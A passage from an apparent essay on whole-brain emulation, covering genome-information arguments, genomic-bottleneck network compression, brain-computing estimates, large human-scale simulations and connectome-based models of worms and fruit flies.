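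In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2010) objects that there is "no such thing as the brain prior to its interaction with the environment". The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. He considers whether Kurzweil meant only to separate the design of a generic brain from the memories in a particular one, but answers that the design itself depends on input.

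Novella is right about the biology. A brain never contains only what its genome put there, so Kurzweil's limit does not describe any actual brain, but it can still describe what a programmer has to supply. Light, gravity and speech carry a great deal of information, but nobody has to write it if the emulation has a body and a world, real or simulated. The input does not have to be exactly right either, since children grow up in very different places and nearly all learn to see and speak. The chemical and physical signals that reach a brain in the womb might be harder to supply, because no camera or microphone can provide them.

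Both critics also reject Kurzweil's claim that the brain is simple because its modules repeat. Myers points out that the cortex's pyramidal neurons share a basic form, but each is unique in ways the genome does not specify. Novella adds that each repeated module has its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain. The primary visual cortex, where neurons form an orderly map of the visual field, is the easiest case and a poor guide to regions that handle abstract thought.

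However, not all of these differences need extra instructions. Even the rule for wiring a grid gives every neuron a different set of partners, because each sits in a different place. Differences that come from chance matter greatly for copying a particular brain, but someone building a generic brain could replace them with other random differences of the same kind. Novella's objection is therefore strongest where the connections follow a meaningful pattern that neither position nor ordinary experience can produce. Nobody knows how common such patterns are.

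### What the limit leaves open

The program is hard to find even though the genome is small. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, and almost all of them are useless. Evolution produced the human genome only after hundreds of millions of years of selection among what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals". A short program can also take a very long time to run, as the Go example shows.

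The length of a genome also doesn't measure how much useful information it contains. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. Few people would conclude from this that its brain has a more complicated design than ours.

The genome argument shows that one route to human intelligence starts from a small genome, a cell to decode it and an ordinary childhood. People would therefore not have to write out hundreds of terabytes of connections by hand. The argument is helpful if the goal is human-level performance, because builders can use any decoder and learning method that works, and in machine learning the training code is already much shorter than the list of weights it produces. It is less helpful if the goal is a generic human brain, because builders would need rules that produce a specifically human brain and could not choose whichever decoder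 was most convenient.

Zador uses much the same arithmetic as Kurzweil, but to argue that the starting design, though small, matters more than machine-learning researchers usually assume. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups reared by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. A blank network with a general learning rule would not explain any of these behaviours. The genome must somehow produce circuits that already work, or nearly work, before the animal has learned much.

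### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a short description could produce a working artificial network. They used a large network, the p-network (for phenotype), to perform the task, and a small one, the g-network (for genome), to generate the p-network's weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole p-network.

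They trained the two together in a cycle:

1. Start with a p-network whose weights are random, and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the ones that the g-network generates.
4. Return to the brief training and repeat the cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

The small network cannot memorise all the weights, so it has to find regularities in them. Shuvaev and colleagues write the aim as minimising

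J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the error that the generated network makes before any further training, H is the complexity of the genome G, and γ sets how heavily complexity counts. In practice, they fixed the size of the g-network and minimised the error. The test was how well the p-network performed straight after the g-network had generated it.

| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
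|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% correct, against about 98% for an ordinary trained network |
| The same task with a smaller genome | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Recognising objects in colour images (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct, against 89% for an ordinary trained network |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | Up to about 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level |
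| Making a simulated cheetah run (HalfCheetah) | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

Random guessing would score 10% on either image task. In the 322-fold case, fewer than 2,000 parameters generated a network with 636,010 parameters. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, performance on the digits fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their overall distribution.

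This is good evidence that a short description can give a network useful abilities before it learns anything for itself. In the CIFAR-10 test, the networks started at a higher level but did not learn faster. They improved along the same curve as a network that had started from random weights and reached that level.

The inherited structure was sometimes too specialised. A genome evolved on handwritten digits made a network learn to recognise clothing slightly more slowly. But a genome evolved on the colour images cut the training time for reading house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights cut it by the same amount, but the genome had 92 times fewer parameters. The advantage came from the early layers of the network, which pick up general features of images. Copying only the last two layers slowed learning.

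Compression even improved the cheetah's behaviour. Networks trained in the ordinary way often made it tumble or slide along on its back, whereas the compressed networks made it run normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. Shuvaev and colleagues think that the small genome had no room for tricks that worked only in the original environment. If the same is true of animals, the genome's limited size may be an advantage, because it favours rules that work in many situations.

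The highest successful compression in these experiments so far is about 3,500-fold, and a human genome would need about 170 times more, or 600,000-fold. Some of the compression achieved probably reflects redundancy in the networks and not the power of the wiring rules, because engineers can often delete 90% of an ordinary artificial network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

Shuvaev and colleagues have a reason to expect higher ratios in larger networks. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label, so labels of 37 digits would be enough for all 86 billion neurons in a human brain. A small g-network could therefore refer to any pair of them. The experiments do not show whether it could also generate useful connections for all of them, which is a much harder question.

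The compression ratios also leave out some structure that the researchers supplied by hand. For the digits, they labelled the input neurons with each pixel's position. For the colour images, they kept a standard architecture that engineers had designed for vision. They used gradient-based training for both networks, and each round of learning passed directly into the genome. Animals cannot inherit learned synapses this way, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, and the method is self-organising only in the broad sense.

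*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up two years later, used a small generator to wire together repeated modules, which is closer to Kurzweil's picture of the cortex. The networks had to report whether the last few digits of a binary sequence added up to an odd or even number in one memory task, and whether the latest digit matched an earlier one in another. The researchers first trained a single module of 20 to 80 neurons. Each time the network mastered a sequence length, they added another copy of the module and made the task one step longer, reaching 40 steps in their tests of robustness.

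They then compared two ways of setting the connections between modules. Training the connections directly meant adjusting thousands of new weights for every large module they added. With a generator, the number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant as the task got longer. The generated connections were also much more regular. Two to six basic patterns were enough to reconstruct most of their variation across 30 modules, compared with more than 25 for directly trained connections. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also coped better with random changes to their weights. However, some generators took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

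Hamidi and colleagues therefore support Kurzweil on one point, that repeated modules can have useful, varied connections without a separate instruction for each connection. But their tasks suit this approach unusually well. Working out whether a longer sequence is odd or even means repeating the same operation once more, so a regular pattern of wiring can do it, but a person's memories are not regular in this way.

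### Why one person's memories need measuring

Identical twins who each memorise a different telephone number have practically the same genome, and their brains grow and learn by the same rules. A program that receives only the genome and the rules has the same input for both twins, so it must give the same answer for both and cannot recover the right number for each. Better neuroscience would not help, because the missing information is not in the rules. Ten random digits take only about 33 bits, but a lifetime of names, faces, places and skills must take vastly more.

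Zador similarly separates innate abilities from what an animal learns. A young rat's brain forms a map of space the first time the animal explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, though the maps depend on where the rat goes. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. In both cases, a genome might supply the general mechanism but not the particular maps or faces.

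Chance creates a further difference between emulating a generic brain and emulating an individual. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to a generative model in machine learning in *The Genomic Code* (2024), meaning a compressed description that can produce many different examples. Decoding it involves randomness, so the results vary. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the genomic bottleneck algorithm in which the genome encodes a range of likely values for each weight and the program draws one at random. Any typical draw will do for a generic brain, so a computer can generate the random numbers, but to copy a particular woman the program needs the results of the draws that happened in her.

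In principle, a complete record of her life could replace a measurement of her brain. The record would need every signal that changed her synapses and every random event in her development that affected her wiring, starting before birth. Nobody has such a record of anyone, so her brain is the only place to find most of the information.

General rules could still reduce how much researchers have to measure. The 450-terabyte list treats every possible partner as equally likely, but real neurons connect more often to some cells than to others. If researchers could predict part of the wiring from the cells' types and positions, they would only have to record where her brain differs from the prediction. But they would have to examine her brain to find those differences, and the connections that store her memories are likely to be among the hardest to predict, because they depend on what happened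 to her.

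## How much computing does a brain need, and have machines of that size produced one?

Even with all the necessary measurements of a brain, researchers would need a computer big enough to run the emulation. Lanier and Kurzweil both expected such computers to be built, but argued about what would still be missing. By several estimates, these computers now exist. Teams in Japan and China have run networks with roughly as many neurons as a human brain, and none of these networks has held a conversation, made a plan or learned a skill. This seems to support Lanier, though how strongly depends on what the teams put into their networks.

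### What one neuron computes

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is about the cheapest one that still produces spikes. It treats the cell's membrane as a leaky store of electric charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest is the voltage without input, I(t) is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ determines how quickly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to a lower value.

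Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest. A steady current that can only raise the voltage by 15 millivolts will never make the cell fire. A current that could raise it by 25 millivolts makes the cell fire after about 32 milliseconds, and then about 31 times a second if the voltage resets to its resting value each time.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the membrane, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand, but it reproduces the shape of each spike as well as its timing.

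In their basic forms, both are point-neuron models, which ignore differences in voltage between the branches of the dendrites. A compartment model includes these differences by dividing the cell into segments, with current flowing between neighbouring ones. If the segments also have their own ion channels, a branch can produce a local spike before the cell as a whole fires. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can then have a different effect from the same inputs scattered over the tree. A point neuron that just adds up its inputs responds the same way in both cases. Some compartment models have thousands of segments, although Zanichelli and colleagues, citing Carlsmith, say that two to five may be enough in many situations.

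In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tried to measure this extra complexity. They fed random input to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let a dendritic branch respond disproportionately to strong input. Without these receptors in the cell model, one hidden layer was enough.

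The number of layers measures only how hard the cell is for one kind of network to imitate, so it doesn't show that every neuron does as much computing as a deep network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues designed a unit with slowly fading internal memories and two stages of nonlinear processing, loosely modelled on dendrites. It imitated the same cell with fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters, while the earlier network needed millions.

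This greatly changes estimates for a whole brain. Suppose each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond. With ten million parameters per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations a second, and with 10,000 parameters, about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Both totals are probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells with only a few inputs. But both programs imitate the same cell, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the choice of program, and better software can reduce the hardware a brain model needs.

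Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) studied tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. They found dendritic spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when it was stronger. In principle, these spikes let a single branch respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a basic point neuron cannot do. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud and colleagues (2024) based a complexity score on the method of Beniaguev's team. Their models of human pyramidal cells scored higher than their models of rat cells, mainly because of the size and branching of the dendrites and the behaviour of the NMDA receptors.

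These studies show what a neuron can do, but a working brain may not use all of it. A cell could respond in a complicated way to random input, yet mostly receive input for which a much simpler rule describes its response well. Deciding how much detail to keep in an emulation will require tests on whole circuits as well as single cells.

### Estimates for a whole brain

Bostrom estimated in 1998 how much computing a brain does by multiplying four numbers:

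10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

He thought the true value could be much lower, and the firing rate is the most obvious reason. Neurons in human cortex typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at baseline, and at those rates the same calculation gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶.

Bostrom describes a different approach, taken by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Engineers know how to program a computer to find edges in an image, which is one of the retina's functions. Moravec compared the computing this takes with the number of neurons that do it in the eye, then scaled up to the whole brain. He estimated 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1,000 for each neuron.

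This figure is low because it assumes an efficient shortcut for every part of the brain. Bostrom considered such shortcuts plausible because he saw no reason to think the cortex has less redundancy than the retina. But he accepted that nobody understood the cortex well enough to write them, and that people might manage it only after building human-level AI. Programming a computer as small as Moravec's would therefore take a great deal of understanding. Someone who understands less has to simulate more detail, and so needs a bigger computer.

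Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the computing a brain needs in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and unlikely that anyone would need more than 10²¹. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the range in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which runs from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ depending on how much biological detail an emulation needs.

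The American supercomputer El Capitan, which they put at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, is a useful yardstick.

| Estimate | Operations a second | El Capitan by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 17,000 times faster |
| Carlsmith, probably enough for human performance | 10¹⁵ | 1,700 times faster |
| Bostrom, each neuron simulated separately | 10¹⁷ | 17 times faster |
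| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10²¹ | 600 times too slow |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed emulation | 10³⁰ | 600 billion times too slow |

Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ operations a second by 2015 or 2024, depending on how fast they improved. El Capitan runs at well over that speed, so hardware met this part of his forecast on time. Those who think an emulation must follow individual molecules can still argue that today's hardware is far too slow.

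Zanichelli and colleagues also make two estimates of their own, one with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and the other with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. In both, they conclude that a single modern graphics processor (GPU) could run a fly's brain, a mouse's would need a small cluster of GPUs, and a human's would need a cluster like the largest used for AI. Neither estimate includes long-term plasticity, so the models could not form new memories.

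The amount of arithmetic also depends on whether the program updates synapses that no spike has reached. Many simulators update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically a tenth of a millisecond. For 100 trillion synapses, that requires 10¹⁸ updates for each second of brain time. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. At 0.5 to 4 spikes a second per synapse, it needs 5 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁴ updates, thousands of times fewer. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and the method suits Hodgkin–Huxley neurons poorly because their state changes continuously.

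### Why memory and communication are the limits

Bostrom expected speed to be a greater problem than memory. Computers had long come with about one byte of memory for each operation they could perform per second. He thought a synapse probably stored about one byte but carried about 100 signals a second, so a computer fast enough to emulate a brain would have more than enough memory.

The ratio of memory to processing speed has since fallen sharply. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004 and could do 41 trillion operations a second, or about 0.25 bytes for each operation per second. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, or about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second. Data transfer has also improved more slowly than processing. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which processors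 can fetch data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can send it to each other has grown 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these gains compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold respectively.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one recent GPU can easily supply. But it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU they consider has 288 gigabytes.

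This affects brain models more than many other programs because they do little arithmetic with each number they fetch. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find thousands of synapses, whose target cells may be scattered across its memory, and do a small sum for each one. Many of the targets will also be on other processors.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) describes the largest human-scale run of 2026, a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model needs at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes to fit in memory, and the full run used 18,432. On average, each process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others in messages of 357 bytes. LineShine's network works best with packets many times larger, and messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent one at a time.

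The run sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Feng and colleagues' figures for each node imply a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for the nodes they used, so the simulation used about 1% of the nodes' arithmetic capacity. A computer with faster processors but the same memory and network would probably not have run it much faster.

Because signals take time to travel along axons, the program can bundle spikes together and send them early, while other calculations continue. It can also avoid storing synapses by regenerating them from a random seed whenever they are needed. In tests on a small part of the model, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original.

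The computer can regenerate synapses from a seed only because they start out random and never change. If their strengths depended on what the network had learned, no seed could reproduce them, and the computer would have to store them. Adding lasting plasticity would bring back the memory problem.

Neuromorphic computers implement the event-driven approach in hardware, using chips designed for spiking networks. One of the largest, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That is over 1% of the neurons in a human brain but only about 0.1% of the synapses, so connections are again harder to scale than neurons.

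### What the large simulations did

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Switzerland produced an influential early example. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) modelled just under a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. They reconstructed a sample of cells and used them to fill the volume with neurons of the right types. Nobody had mapped the synapses in that tissue, so an algorithm placed them where axons came close to dendrites, then removed enough to match measured statistics.

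The result was a very detailed model of a typical piece of cortex. Changing the calcium level switched it between synchronised and irregular activity, and it reproduced several findings from living animals without special tuning. But it represented only a small piece of tissue without a body, so nobody could expect much behaviour from it.

Markram said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013, the European Union began funding his much larger Human Brain Project. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its direction the following year, and the project moved towards building shared tools and databases. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without producing an emulation of a human brain.

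The project's tools outlasted it. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann credits the project with more than a decade of support for NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking networks. The project's history is good evidence against Markram's timetable, but weaker evidence about whether emulation can work, because the project had largely changed its aims before it ended.

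Later runs were much larger. The table gives their speed relative to a living brain where the published account includes it.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Speed | Where the wiring came from | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | – | Sampled cells and rules for placing synapses | Reproduced patterns of activity in cortical tissue |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 times slower | Connection probabilities from anatomical studies | Reproduced neural firing during a reflex eye movement |
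| Fudan University's digital brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 times slower | Brain scans | Matched scans of brain activity and predicted emotional ratings |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | – | Databases of cell types and regional connections | Produced resting activity |
| CerebroSim, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | Brain scans, with random individual synapses | Produced resting activity in normal and epileptic versions |

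Of the later four models, only the cerebellum model reproduced activity behind a specific bodily function, the reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the firing rate of the model's Purkinje cells (the cerebellum's output neurons) varied between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range of 20 to 100 recorded in various animals. This is encouraging, but the recorded range is wide, and the cerebellum is a favourable case because its wiring is unusually repetitive.

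The Fudan model produced the most interesting results, which also need the most careful interpretation. Its builders divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across. They estimated the number of neurons in each cube from one type of scan, the connections between cubes from another, and the share of connections that stayed local from a third. They then adjusted the model until its simulated blood-flow signals resembled those recorded from people judging pictures in a scanner.

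Zanichelli and colleagues report a correlation above 0.98 in the regions that received input, and 0.75 across the cortex. These figures don't establish that the model is close to a working copy, because its builders had tuned it using the same kind of blood-flow signal, so some agreement was to be expected, and very different circuits could produce the same signals. After training, the model also predicted people's emotional ratings of the pictures with a correlation of 0.655, which accounts for about 43% of the variation in the ratings. This is a real link to behaviour, but the model is still far from looking at a picture and feeling or saying anything about it.

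The team behind the mouse model chose detail over size. Each neuron has many compartments, and the data on cell types and connections between brain regions came from the Allen Institute. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes the model as simulating "both form and function" across 86 regions, but the caption to an animation in the Allen Institute's version of the release describes the cortex in a resting state. Researchers may later use the model to study seizures or Alzheimer's disease, as the release suggests, but a resting cortex cannot show whether the model could see or learn.

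The detail took a lot of computing power. Feng and colleagues note that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, which is about 60 neurons per node. CerebroSim fitted about 4.7 million neurons on each LineShine node. Those nodes are only some 40 to 50 times more powerful than Fugaku's, so detail probably accounts for most of the difference, though the two simulations may also have run at different speeds. The human cortex has about 1,800 times as many neurons as the mouse model, so simulating it with the same computing power per neuron would take about 1,800 Fugakus.

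At the other extreme, CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and assigns them to nearly 20,000 small regions, or voxels, according to the volume of grey matter in each. Diffusion scans provide the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another. The individual synapses, their strengths and their delays are random.

CerebroSim has as many synapses as a human brain by a common estimate, but its wiring contains very little measured information about where a person's synapses go. A table with one entry for every pair of voxels has about 400 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The 450-terabyte list of a whole brain's connections would be nearly 300,000 times as large.

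Feng and colleagues show sample output from 5,638 neurons in an area of cortex that deals with touch. They describe the normal version as stable and the epileptic version as more irregular and clustered, but do not compare either pattern with neural recordings from a person. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking models and the signals from brain scanners. Their claim that the system makes such models practical for studying brain disorders therefore seems premature. So far, they have shown that the software can run a network this large, which is an impressive engineering result.

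### Do these results support Lanier?

A computer can now run 86 billion simplified neurons without producing anything like a human mind. This supports the claim that fast hardware is not enough, and it is evidence against the idea that intelligence appears once a network has enough neurons and synapses.

But neither Lanier nor Kurzweil holds that view. Kurzweil was relying on models of brain regions and on learning, and a human-sized network with mostly random connections has neither. Both men would have expected it not to think, so its failure to do so does little to show which of them is right.

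The missing data also limits what the results show about emulation. Shuffling the connections in a living person's brain would presumably erase their memories and abilities too, so a random network's failure doesn't show that an accurately wired one would fail. Accurate wiring might still not be enough, because the model might have the wrong kind of neuron or lack some essential chemistry. These runs changed too many things at once to separate the possible causes.

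Some of the omissions count in Lanier's favour. Feng and colleagues had one of the world's fastest computers but left out plasticity because, they explain, there was not enough biological evidence to set its parameters reliably across a whole brain. The Allen Institute says that even vastly more computing power could leave gaps, where scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. More hardware will not fill these gaps by itself, although it may help researchers test their guesses. The institute expects human brain emulation to take a few more decades.

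The self-organisation reply has not had a fair test at this scale either. It requires a network that changes through experience, but in these models a program laid out the initial wiring by statistical rules. None of them then had a period of learning comparable to a childhood in which to refine that wiring.

Speed would be a serious obstacle to simulating a childhood. At its fastest, the Fudan model ran 65 times slower than a living brain, so five years of simulated childhood would take 325 years. Adding plasticity would require more computation. Current hardware may be large enough to hold the network of a generic human brain but still far too slow for it to learn as a child does. That would require a faster computer, a much more efficient program, or a way to start with wiring that already works.

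## What happens when a mapped nervous system is run as a program?

The human-scale runs had about the right number of neurons but mostly random connections. Researchers have since mapped nearly every synapse between the neurons of a few small animals, which have far fewer neurons. Running such a map as a program is the most direct test so far of Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that people could copy a brain without understanding it. If they are right, a program given the map and a simple rule for each neuron should reproduce the animal's behaviour without anyone having designed that behaviour.

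### From a wiring diagram to a running model

To make a connectome, researchers cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron's branches through the stack. People then correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish.

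The finished map contains no activity, so modellers have to add rules that produce some. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a recipe for the fruit fly that later projects have copied:

1. Treat the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection.
2. Predict from the microscope images which transmitter each neuron releases, and use the prediction to make its connections excitatory or inhibitory.
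3. Give every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with the same constants.
4. Make a chosen set of sensory neurons fire at a chosen rate, and record which other neurons fire as a result.

When a neuron in this model fires, each of its targets receives an input of

Δg = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses and s is +1 for an excitatory neuron or −1 for an inhibitory one. The target fires if its voltage rises by 7 millivolts, from −52 to −45. But the input fades within a few milliseconds while the charge leaks away, so a single spike can only make a resting neuron fire if it arrives through about 160 synapses. The average connection in a recent fly map has three. Most neurons therefore need many inputs close together.

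In Shiu and colleagues' model, only the connections and synapse counts are measurements. Another program predicted the transmitters. The thresholds and time constants come from earlier fly models and recordings, and are the same for every neuron because nobody has measured them cell by cell. Shiu and colleagues chose one number themselves, the 0.275 millivolts. The model has no background activity, neuromodulators or learning.

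### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so it may seem the obvious animal to emulate first. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and the open project OpenWorm has been working to simulate the whole animal. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) connected a network of 279 neurons to simulated muscles and a body, and made it move like a worm by injecting currents into selected neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such models now reproduce specific behaviours, which is still well short of everything a worm does.

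The worm has so few neurons that computing power cannot be the obstacle. Most of them pass on graded signals rather than firing spikes, so a modeller cannot reuse the fly method unchanged. Measurements in living worms also show signals spreading differently from predictions based on the anatomy. The worm is therefore good evidence for Allen and Greaves's complaint that a scan does not specify how the scanned parts behave.

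### Checking the model against living flies

Shiu and colleagues began with feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Sugar-sensing neurons also activate MN9 in the model, but this alone proves little because the team set the model's one free parameter to make this happen. A more encouraging result is that sugar on one side of the model fly activates the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits how living flies bend the proboscis towards food.

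They then ran a broader test on 106 types of neuron from the feeding region. They activated each type in the model and in living flies genetically altered so that light makes the chosen neurons fire. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 moved the proboscis.

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%, but this overstates how well the model did. Only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

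The tests covered feeding and antenna cleaning. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu's team could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the tests that used light, according to *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. This is a high success rate for such a simple model, though both behaviours are close to reflexes.

Some of the mistakes have plausible explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but the model doesn't reproduce this. Phantom inhibits a second cell, which inhibits a third, which drives MN9. In a living fly, activating Phantom probably releases the third cell from inhibition. In the model, no cells fire until some are stimulated, so the second cell is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect.

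Another type of neuron, Usnea, has a strong effect in living flies but none in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it relies on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model omits. When they reduced, only in Usnea, the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model lacked one of the ways the cell signals, even though the map had the right connections.

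### Rewired controls

A model can also succeed for reasons mostly unrelated to its wiring, because many large networks pass some activity from sensory neurons to motor neurons. Researchers test for this with a rewired control, a copy of the model with its connections shuffled. If the copy does as well as the original, the measured wiring was not responsible for the result. In Shiu and colleagues' test, sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions.

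The result of the comparison depends on what the shuffle preserves. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, illustrates this with the brain of a fly larva. Therianos ran the brain's core of 2,825 neurons without fitting any constants to individual neurons, then compared it with two kinds of control. One was a random network with the same size and density. The other kept each neuron's number of partners and total outgoing strength but shuffled which neurons it connected to.

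He also measured how much the network amplifies activity in a single step, relative to its long-run gain. The real brain scored 1.33, close to the average of 1.31 for the more careful rewirings and well below the random network's 2.08. The brain's low amplification therefore comes almost entirely from the coarse statistics of its wiring, not from its exact connections.

The exact wiring did affect how far activity spread in the model. When Therianos stimulated a few input neurons, activity stayed within a fifth of the core in the real network, but reached two-thirds of it in the careful rewirings and all of it in the random network. His model is simplified, and he makes no claim about activity in living larvae. Still, even the careful rewirings confined activity more than the random network did, so outperforming a random network is weak evidence that the exact wiring matters.

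### An untuned brain and nerve cord

Shiu's map covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, so nobody could use it to follow a signal to the legs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates and colleagues, 2026) presents a map that joins the two in one female fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, an October 2026 preprint, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned this map into a spiking network of 172,433 neurons. They kept every constant from Shiu's model and tuned nothing.

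Before connecting the network to a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known. They wrote down three criteria in advance. Stimulating the start of the pathway had to change the firing at its end, the effect had to fall by at least half in a rewired control, and the result had to match a stated feature of the animal's behaviour. Seven pathways passed, including the sugar response, its suppression by bitter tastes, and the visual pathway that detects approaching objects. The researchers had expected the bitter test to fail because most direct connections along that path are excitatory.

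The other eight fell short for different reasons.

| Pathway | What happened in the model | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giant fibre to the take-off muscle | No response | In the animal, electrical synapses carry much of the signal, and the map omits them |
| DNa01, a steering neuron | Worked only partly, and needed background activity | It steers by reducing activity on one side, and a silent network has none to reduce |
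| DNp09, which starts forward walking | With background activity, it reduced leg activity | The same neuron can make living flies freeze, depending on their state |
| MDN, which starts backward walking | Activated leg neurons | The model cannot distinguish forward from backward |
| Sugar sensors on the legs | No response | The pathway supplies only 0.02% of its target's input |
| LC4, a looming detector, on its own | No response at the planned level of stimulation | Stronger stimulation worked |
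| LC16, which makes flies retreat | No leg activity at any level | Unclear, though its signal normally runs through MDN |
| LC10a, which guides courtship | Conducted the signal | The rewired control did too |

The clearest case is the giant fibre, which makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for take-off. The motor neuron began to respond when Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand in place of the missing electrical synapses. With a strong enough connection, the motor neuron fired once for every spike in the giant fibre.

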